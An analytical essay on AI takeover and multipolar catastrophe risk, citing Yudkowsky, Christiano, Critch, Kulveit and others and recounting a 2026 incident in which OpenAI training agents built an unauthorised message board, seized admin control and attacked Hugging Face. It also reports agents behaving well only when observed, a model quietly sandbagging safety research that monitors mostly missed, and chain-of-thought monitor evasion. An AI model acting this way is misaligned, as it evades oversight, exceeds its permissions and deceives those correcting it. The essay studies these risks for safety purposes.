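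Training may also change how the tendency appears without removing it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3% after an early stage of training and 15.1% in the finished version. The rate of rescuing the other agent's file fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, so a developer who tested only for that would have thought the problem was mostly solved, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5%.

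A sympathetic monitor could let a dangerous AI continue even without any loyalty to other AIs. Wijk and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their investigation. One agent in the July attack had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The AI that analysed the agent's record did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that either AI was lying.

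## Can people notice a bad turn and correct it in time?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because people can survive a misaligned AI and learn from it only while AIs are too weak to defeat humanity. In their view, the first AI able to defeat humanity must therefore already have safe goals. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

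In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that tests on weaker AIs may miss the most important failures. An AI with no chance of overthrowing its developers gives little evidence of what it would do if it had one. Developers could simulate such a chance and train the AI to behave well in the simulation, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce superficial fixes that fail in a much more capable AI.

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from earlier failures. If AI abilities rise gradually, misaligned AIs should cause trouble before they can take over. Some of that trouble would serve as warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a larger danger.

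Whether people can correct a bad turn in time depends mainly on how much of the danger they can detect in weaker AIs. Suppose the first AI able to win has a 60% chance of being misaligned if developers learn nothing beforehand, and each round of failure and repair halves the part of that risk that is detectable in weaker AIs. If all of it is detectable, four rounds cut the risk to under 4%. If only half is, four rounds leave a risk of about 32%, and further rounds can't bring it below 30%.

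With many developers, an AI must be more capable to win against strong rivals, which gives people longer to learn. But each developer whose AI reaches that level makes its own critical first try, so people have to succeed at more than one.

### How long did people take to react in July?

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of whether people respond to early warnings. The timeline below combines dates from OpenAI's technical report on the incident with some from Wijk and colleagues.

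| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message on an improvised message board |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic causes an outage. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the software service that hosts the board, and take it offline |
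| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt version of the service |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI discovers that its own agents were probably responsible and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
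| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model involved |
| 29 July | Staff from METR and Redwood Research agree on the terms of an outside investigation |
| 26 August | The outside investigators publish their findings |

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack began. Staff knew about the message board in May and in June. But when the outage came in July, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance. Their teams blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, then restarted the tests, and about a day later the agents had a new board.

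The delay may also have made the behaviour worse. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates the start of training for the "highly persistent" model to 11 June, when the model could read messages left by earlier models. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the model. Training had reinforced the behaviour, and this kind of feedback makes an attractor hard to leave. It was happening while people still regarded the problem as a software fault.

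OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident, while investigating the 19 July alert about a separate attack on its own computers. Staff found login details for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the logins because its attacker had used them. By then, nine days had passed since an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

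People also did not stop the attack at its height. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed the many agents that stopped early on 12 July. Hugging Face's lockout came the next day, after activity had fallen sharply.

The account of what people knew comes mainly from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days on the premises, and their terms excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR had asked for more after the attack became public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted independent researchers to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. July's warning was far from the first, since METR had already documented 44 incidents across the industry in which agents deliberately acted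 against users' intentions.

### How many chances are left?

OpenAI stopped the research model 74 days after the first message appeared on the board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If each response again took 74 days, people could respond between two and five times in that period. If faster AI progress shortened the period to three weeks, they would not have time to complete a single response.

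A faster response would improve these odds. OpenAI now uses automated monitors during training and testing to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. If the alert is severe and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued even though staff had found that agents were using an unauthorised message board.

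OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But the company reached this conclusion when it already knew what to look for, and the next dangerous behaviour may look different.

There is also evidence that OpenAI corrected the behaviour itself. It built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, that model never did so when tested without the safeguards used in public products, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time. On this measure, the company learned from a failure and fixed it within months, as Christiano would predict.

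But Astra had a different problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. This kind of failure could interfere with correction itself, because AI companies increasingly use AI to look for flaws in other AI. A model that quietly does this badly could leave them thinking that a safety method had failed, or that a successor was safer than it was. People did find the problem while it was still survivable, so it counts as a warning shot too. The case also shows that removing one bad behaviour doesn't prevent another from appearing in the same model.

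Monitoring may become harder as well. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors in adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra relied less on written reasoning than its predecessor. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the ability to monitor that reasoning is a core part of the company's strategy and has no good substitute at present.

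### When the AI knows it is a test

Another obstacle is that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants, Christiano said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made the results less informative, according to Transformer. OpenAI's score of 0% for exceeding the authorised target is therefore encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have learned either to respect limits or to recognise this kind of test.

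Tests can still expose a misaligned AI if it sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a misaligned model recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in half of the others. Each test then has a 2.5% chance of exposing it, and the chance that 100 tests all miss it is only about 8%. If the model recognises 99.9% of tests, however, that chance rises to about 95%. Developers can run more tests, but a model that recognises one test will tend to recognise similar ones.

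People may notice signs of a dangerous AI but disagree about what the signs mean. Christiano argued that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was dangerous or whether a government or technology company was abusing its power. An aligned AI from another developer could help people assess the evidence, but they would have to know which AI to believe.

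The July incident caused some of this confusion even though the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. For several days, OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims of an attack that its own agents had carried out. An AI that set out to mislead people could probably make it much harder to work out who was responsible.

Christiano also warned that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. He thinks the world may already lack good enough ways to slow AI development, and that developers should hold off on training bigger and smarter models until they have built the means to slow down later. He holds this view even though he expects developers to learn a lot from early failures. Those lessons will help only if developers can stop long enough to apply them.

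### Attempts to build a brake

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), it asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea and wrote that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees' statement could help governments prepare, but it doesn't commit any company to slowing down or specify when one should.

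In September, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time to understand dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. This answers Yudkowsky only in part, because it assumes that the models available during that time would fail in the same ways as later ones.

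Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Agreements between companies are harder to arrange than evaluator access, partly because rivals that agree to limit their output may break competition law.

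Outside evaluators have since begun work inside both leading companies. Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in November. If such evaluators had been inside OpenAI in May, they might have heard about the message board and asked why nobody was treating it as a safety problem. They can raise an alarm, and both companies let them publish their findings with some redactions. But they can't stop a training run or see what happens at a company that doesn't admit them.

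In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposes turning some of these practices into law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit could help keep progress from outrunning even honest and competent oversight, which evaluators alone can't do. But it would need a measure of progress that companies can't easily manipulate, and the gap between pretraining loss and capability shows how hard that is to find. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

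Companies have more reason to prevent harm if they expect courts to make them pay for it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, and the threat of damages loses its force when the harm is so large that no company could pay for it or no court would be left to order payment.

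The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could prevent a war by stopping one government from mistaking an attack by runaway agents for an attack by the other. But it can't help until someone knows where the attack came from. In July, OpenAI didn't find that out until nine days after the break-in, and an AI-driven conflict between two states might be over by then.

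### Does competition speed up correction or prevent it?

Amodei thinks competition can make companies safer through what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that rivals soon become more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. OpenAI advertised Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", which suggests it expects buyers to care about alignment.

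Independent organisations also helped in July. Hugging Face, which had its own reasons to watch its computers, discovered and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew about it. If a single company had run every major computer system, there would have been no outsider to notice its mistake. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious warning would reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

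Commercial pressure works best on failures that outsiders can see and that a company can fix without falling behind. A model that breaks into other companies' computers is bad for business, but customers may see nothing wrong with one that quietly does poor safety research. Customer pressure had little to do with OpenAI's disclosure of that problem. Competition also gives a company less reason to correct a problem if the fix would delay its next model by six months.

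OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a developer can stop for a while on its own, but a long pause is harder to sustain. In June, Anthropic had argued that one company stopping alone would mainly change who was in the lead. It wanted several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped, according to Quartz (2026).

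Suppose each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The total risk is about 23%. If one developer stops, the risk falls to about 19%, and that developer alone bears the losses from stopping. The risk falls by even less if the one that stops was the most careful of the five. So all five could keep racing even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

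Whether verification is enough to get developers to stop depends on what they want. Say a developer values a race at 40, a joint slowdown at 80, and racing ahead while the others slow down at 100. It would gain 20 by cheating on a joint slowdown, so evaluators who only expose the cheating may not deter it. A legal penalty above 20 would deter it if cheaters were always caught. If they were caught only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 40. Embedded evaluators and legislation therefore work much better together than either alone.

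State legislators who wrote three AI safety laws have urged the companies to coordinate anyway. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called the recent behaviour of AI models a warning shot and argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But it matters who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit from rules that keep rivals behind it. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which makes a self-serving plan less likely, but they could praise it without giving anything up.

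The hardest case involves rival countries. Christiano fears that the United States will decide that further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. American leaders would then have to either continue development they considered dangerous or stop while the other country went on. Gibbs reports that Christiano called this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome.

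Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give a reason for the US to slow down before any international agreement. Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling them, and may steal models and methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. This effect would be strongest while China is behind and relies on American work, and would fade as Chinese developers made more advances of their own. After that, a slowdown in one country would mostly help the other overtake it. The time to set up a way of slowing down that both countries trust is therefore before the race gets close, which is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

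## Can many AIs cause a catastrophe without any of them seizing power?

Suppose no AI has a secret plan or conspires with its rivals, and each does what its owner asks. Herd argued that such a world could still end in disaster if one owner ordered an attack. Other researchers think people could lose control without any attack, through ordinary decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and how to govern. They think a society with many AIs has its own bad attractor, in which the economy and the state no longer need people. At that point people could no longer change how either works, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

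Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this danger separately from takeover by misaligned AIs because the two depend on different assumptions. Even someone who expects alignment to succeed therefore has a reason to take this danger seriously.

### Getting what we can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that AI will widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. For example, trial and error can show which message makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps much more with persuading Bob than with advising him.

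An AI told to reduce reported crime can either prevent crimes or discourage victims from reporting them. Suppose that preventing one crime costs $10,000 and discouraging one report costs $1,000. With $1 million, the AI can eliminate 100 reports by preventing crimes or 1,000 by silencing victims. At first, people would notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano expects that to become harder as society grows too complex for people to understand unaided, until they need AI to correct the measures too, and that AI will also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a while.

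An AI that was trying to help its user would point out that the measure had stopped working. Christiano allows for this objection, since he says the problem arises if developers fail to make AIs that try to do what people want. In his scenario, no AI has to seize power, but the AIs do have to pursue the measure rather than what the user wants. The growing tendency of o3 to follow its grader is a small example.

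The second half of Christiano's essay describes something closer to an ordinary takeover. Some AIs seek influence for themselves, and they do useful work because that is the best way to get it. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem helpful and honest, they also reward AIs that only seem so. Then a war or a serious cyberattack pushes many automated systems into unfamiliar conditions, and they fail together. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might be the only warning that could persuade them to accept a remedy that requires large sacrifices.

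### Production without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a similar decline that starts with companies. Competing firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it decide faster and make more deals, and the others fall behind. Automated mining, construction and robotics firms begin to trade mostly with one another, and eventually this "production web" needs nothing from outside. People get cheap goods and generous payments for their lost jobs, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving human interests, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans can't survive.

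Critch tells several versions of the story, all of which end in extinction. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the strict countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

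This closely matches the definition of an attractor, with competition pulling society back whenever one company or government tries to leave. But the same author wrote all the endings, so they aren't independent evidence. The stories show only that the order of automation might not matter if competition is strong enough.

The catastrophe Critch describes still depends on some misalignment. His companies stop serving their owners because their real objectives are huge sets of numbers that nobody understands. A company run by aligned AIs could automate completely, join the same network and produce just as efficiently, but its profits would still belong to shareholders, who need food and air.

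Aligned companies could still do part of the damage. In a simple example, 1,000 companies have one owner each. A company can gain 10 for its owner by polluting, which causes 100 of harm spread evenly over all 1,000 owners. Its owner bears only 0.1 of that harm, so a loyal AI would recommend polluting. If every company pollutes, each owner gains 10 and loses 100. Loyal AIs could also help the owners avoid this by calculating the harm, proposing a limit and checking that everyone keeps to it. Each owner would be 90 better off under such an agreement, but would gain 10 by secretly breaking it, so it needs enforcement.

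### Selection among AIs

Competition could also change which AIs exist. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, made this argument in 2023. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as saying that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, and that future AIs will probably be among them. "Selfish" here means spreading at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to. Companies will try many AIs and copy the most successful. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so the second will sometimes earn more and spread further.

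Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and come home with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

Now suppose that 90 restrained AI agents and 10 unrestrained ones start with equal resources. In each round, the restrained agents' resources grow by 5% and the unrestrained agents' by 10%. The two groups are equal when

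90 × 1.05ⁿ = 10 × 1.10ⁿ

which happens after about 47 rounds. After 100 rounds, the unrestrained agents have 92% of everything. No agent has changed its goals or attacked another, and the restrained agents were almost ten times richer at round 47 than at the start. This is much the same process as the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning, with growth rates in place of scores.

A tax can stop the unrestrained agents' share from growing. If a government takes half of their gains, both groups grow by 5% and the shares stay at 90% and 10%. With a slightly higher tax, the unrestrained share shrinks, so restraint becomes the attractor. If the government catches each unrestrained agent only half the time, it has to take the whole gain from those it catches to keep the shares steady. The tax also has to reach almost every unrestrained agent. The table shows what happens if some of the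 ten move to a country that doesn't charge it.

| Unrestrained agents that escape the tax | Rounds until they hold half of all resources |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 1 | 99 |
| 0 | Never |

The tax might also become impossible to pass. If lawmakers could introduce it only while the unrestrained agents and their owners held less than half of all wealth, they would have to act by round 47. They would have 47 years if each round lasted a year, but less than four years if each lasted a month.

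Selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Dogs are friendly largely because people kept the friendly ones, and customers could likewise prefer AIs they trust. But buyers can only select for traits they can see, and an AI may be able to hide its character for longer than a dog can. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it when Astra quietly did worse work on safety research.

### What happens when nobody needs people?

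Competition has shaped companies and states for centuries without removing human control. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because every institution has needed human workers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove that need, and votes and purchases may not be enough on their own to keep institutions serving people.

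In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. A company that keeps careful human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, so employers would need AI sooner.

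People could become richer and still be able to afford less land. Suppose their total income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, so their share of all spending falls from 100% to 10%. If the amount of land is fixed and every buyer, human or AI, spends the same fraction of its money on land, people can afford only a tenth of the land they once had. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs.

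States have needed people as well. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If neglect makes workers 20% less productive and their labour accounts for 60% of the economy, output falls by about 12%. If their labour accounts for only 5%, output falls by 1%, so the government loses little by neglecting them. A ruler who depends on soldiers and police also has to worry that they might refuse an order. Automated forces might not refuse, and they could make protest far less effective.

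Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived. This suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI provides most of their revenue.

Culture affects what people are willing to resist. Ideas used to depend on people to survive and spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs can now create and spread ideas as well. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes acted as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.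 Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because AIs reproduce it easily.

These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it and advertise its benefits. If the state responds by paying everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state just as it stops needing them. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result. That is a personal judgement, and no data support so exact a figure.

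### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. A slide into disaster without serious opposition would be unlike most of history. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

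The objection is strong against any claim that the decline is inevitable, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and explain why it might fail. Expectations can also either hasten or prevent the decline. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that collapses because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a public that expects to lose its influence might stop training for work and lose it sooner, or it might organise to keep it. Social conflict isn't necessarily safer than a quiet decline, because a government that fears unrest has more reason to automate its police.

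AI could help people resist. An AI that served its user could explain a 2,000-page bill, warn that a policy would reduce voters' power, and find thousands of others with the same concern. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with automated institutions. Such delegates would be most useful where people don't see the danger or can't find allies. They would do less for someone who understands the danger but would lose their business by acting alone. That person needs a rule that also binds competitors.

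People might also keep their influence by owning the companies that own the AIs. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that England's landowners entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners remained rich, and nobody had to starve for the entrepreneurs to succeed. The comparison is therefore better evidence that owners of old wealth lose influence than that they lose everything. It also understates the risk from AIs, which don't need the food and air that landowners and entrepreneurs both needed.

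### Three ways for a group of AIs to fail

The failures described so far happen over years, but groups of AIs can also fail in a single encounter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into three types. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way. Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a worse result for everyone than they could have reached. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in the price-fixing described earlier.

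To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they were to move left. Another model described the road scenes to both. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 afterwards, even though each was following sensible rules and both had the goal of letting the ambulance through.

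As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which 15 language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent takes too much, the others often take more as well, and the resource runs out sooner.

GPT-3.5 is far behind today's models, so both results are weak evidence about how future AIs will behave. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating. Conflict may not become rarer, because a more capable agent may simply be better at getting its share first. Aligning each AI with its own user doesn't prevent conflict either, since users disagree with one another.

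### War between AI-armed powers

AI could start a war that no government wanted or hoped to win. In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the retaliation kills everyone.

The danger grows quickly with the number of powers, because any two of them can start a war. Suppose each pair has a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm that starts a war. Over 20 years, two powers have about a 2% chance of war. Five powers form ten pairs, so their chance is about 18%. If people check each alarm and stop nine out of ten false ones, the chance for five powers falls to about 2%. This works only if the people checking have independent information. In another version of Critch's story, officials make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information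 and they launch anyway.

A slower war could also leave humans as victims of a conflict they no longer control. Critch imagines two sides reluctantly building more and more deadly robots until few people are left on either side. People in neutral countries would have even less control over the war. But a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, and each government would have good reason to do so as its own population died.

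Some experimental evidence suggests that AI advisers could make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 study by Rivera and others in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. These were general-purpose models in a game, and no army had trained or tested them for this use. Hammond and colleagues also note that well-designed AI could reduce the danger by taking in more information than a frightened official could, giving honest estimates of its uncertainty, and helping two governments verify an agreement.

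### Governing the shared environment

If the trouble comes from how AIs interact, making each model safer is only part of the solution. Bariach and Law compare AI agents to people in Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", where nobody can trust anyone because no common power enforces the rules. Hobbes's solution was to create a government, without relying on people to become better. Bariach and Law still want developers to align individual models, but with equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact. In their example, a harbourmaster who fined the ten boats could make it worthwhile to turn back for the whales.

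Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, describe such a system in detail in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think human-level general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, and that people might not notice it at first. They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market where agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation.

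Several of the market rules address the problems above. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, so that someone is answerable for what it does. Before taking on a risky job, it would deposit money that it would lose if an independent AI found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast, which might interrupt a chain of failures like the one Christiano fears.

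Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, which makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. The agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95% redundant and a low fee to add new, checkable information. This fee is a practical version of the tax in the selection example. Careful agents may cost more to run, so Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let them charge higher prices. Otherwise buyers would choose cheaper, less careful agents.

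The plan works best inside a closed market, but agents are useful mainly because they can act outside one, and every connection to the real world is also a way out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes sealed markets from open ones, and markets that people design from those that emerge without a designer. It treats an open market that nobody designed as the default. In July, OpenAI's agents set up a message board that no one had approved, which showed how quickly agents can build something similar.

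Tomašev and colleagues admit that human checkers could be overwhelmed by the number of transactions or manipulated by a capable system. Like the four survival stories, their layers of protection also help much less if they share a cause of failure, such as a flaw common to the agents and the AI that judges their disputes. They also worry about how to prevent the capture of the central register of agents, because whoever runs it would hold a great deal of power.

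Rules of this kind would have to cover many countries. Kulveit and colleagues recommend mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on income from AI, but regard such limits mainly as stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and the countries that refuse it may become the most powerful. Kulveit and colleagues also propose regularly measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision. Governments could start collecting these figures now, while people still make most decisions.

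## Would humans survive among several powerful AIs?

Suppose misaligned AIs hold most of the world's power and humans can't take it back. If catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control, it has already happened, and step 4 of the argument adds nothing. If catastrophe means only extinction, the question is still open, because AIs could rule the world and leave people alive.

Writers disagree about how much this difference matters. In the comments on his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that he cares mainly about the long-run future of the universe, and that whether humans end up dead or on a spare asteroid matters little by comparison. A reader later objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

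In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that everyone dies if misaligned AIs take over. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial growth that makes the Earth unlivable, and the rest from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, or because they want them dead. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average death toll to roughly half of humanity. Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative, but on his figures the most likely result of a takeover is that some people survive but humans lose control.

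### Earning less than the price of food

AIs might keep people alive because people are useful. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It can repair its own servers better than people can, but a chip can't search for primes while it is steering a repair robot. The AI might therefore offer people something in exchange for repairs, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

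A person can gain from such a trade and still not earn a living. Suppose an AI and a person can each do either repairs or research, at these rates:

| Worker | If it does only repairs | If it does only research |
|---|---|---|
| One chip for one hour | 100 repairs | 100 units |
| One person for one day | 10 repairs | 1 unit |

The AI gives up one unit of research for each repair it does itself, while the person gives up only 0.1 units. Both are better off if the AI trades the person 0.5 units for each repair. In a day, the person gets 5 units instead of 1, and the AI gives up 5 units instead of the 10 it would lose by doing the repairs itself.

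Now suppose the land that feeds this person could instead hold solar panels that power another 50 units of research a day. The AI would pay up to 50 for the land. The person can never earn more than 10, because above that price the AI would do its own repairs, so the person can't afford to eat. An AI strong enough to take the land would gain 50 a day and lose less than 10 from ending the trade.

Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Comparative advantage did not keep horses out of glue factories once people had cars. The theory assumes that both sides' labour continues to exist, but it isn't always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on.

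Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. In the example, such an AI would have little use for extra solar panels, so the land might cost only 2 units a day, and a person who earned 5 could eat and have some left over. Greater intelligence alone doesn't determine whether people could afford food. If the AI became ten times better at research, the highest possible wage would rise to 100 units, but land would be worth 500 if a shortage of it limited the AI's energy supply.

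### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could give AIs a reason to trade instead of fight. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds that an AI is misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans who expect this have a reason to attack before it does. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other does.

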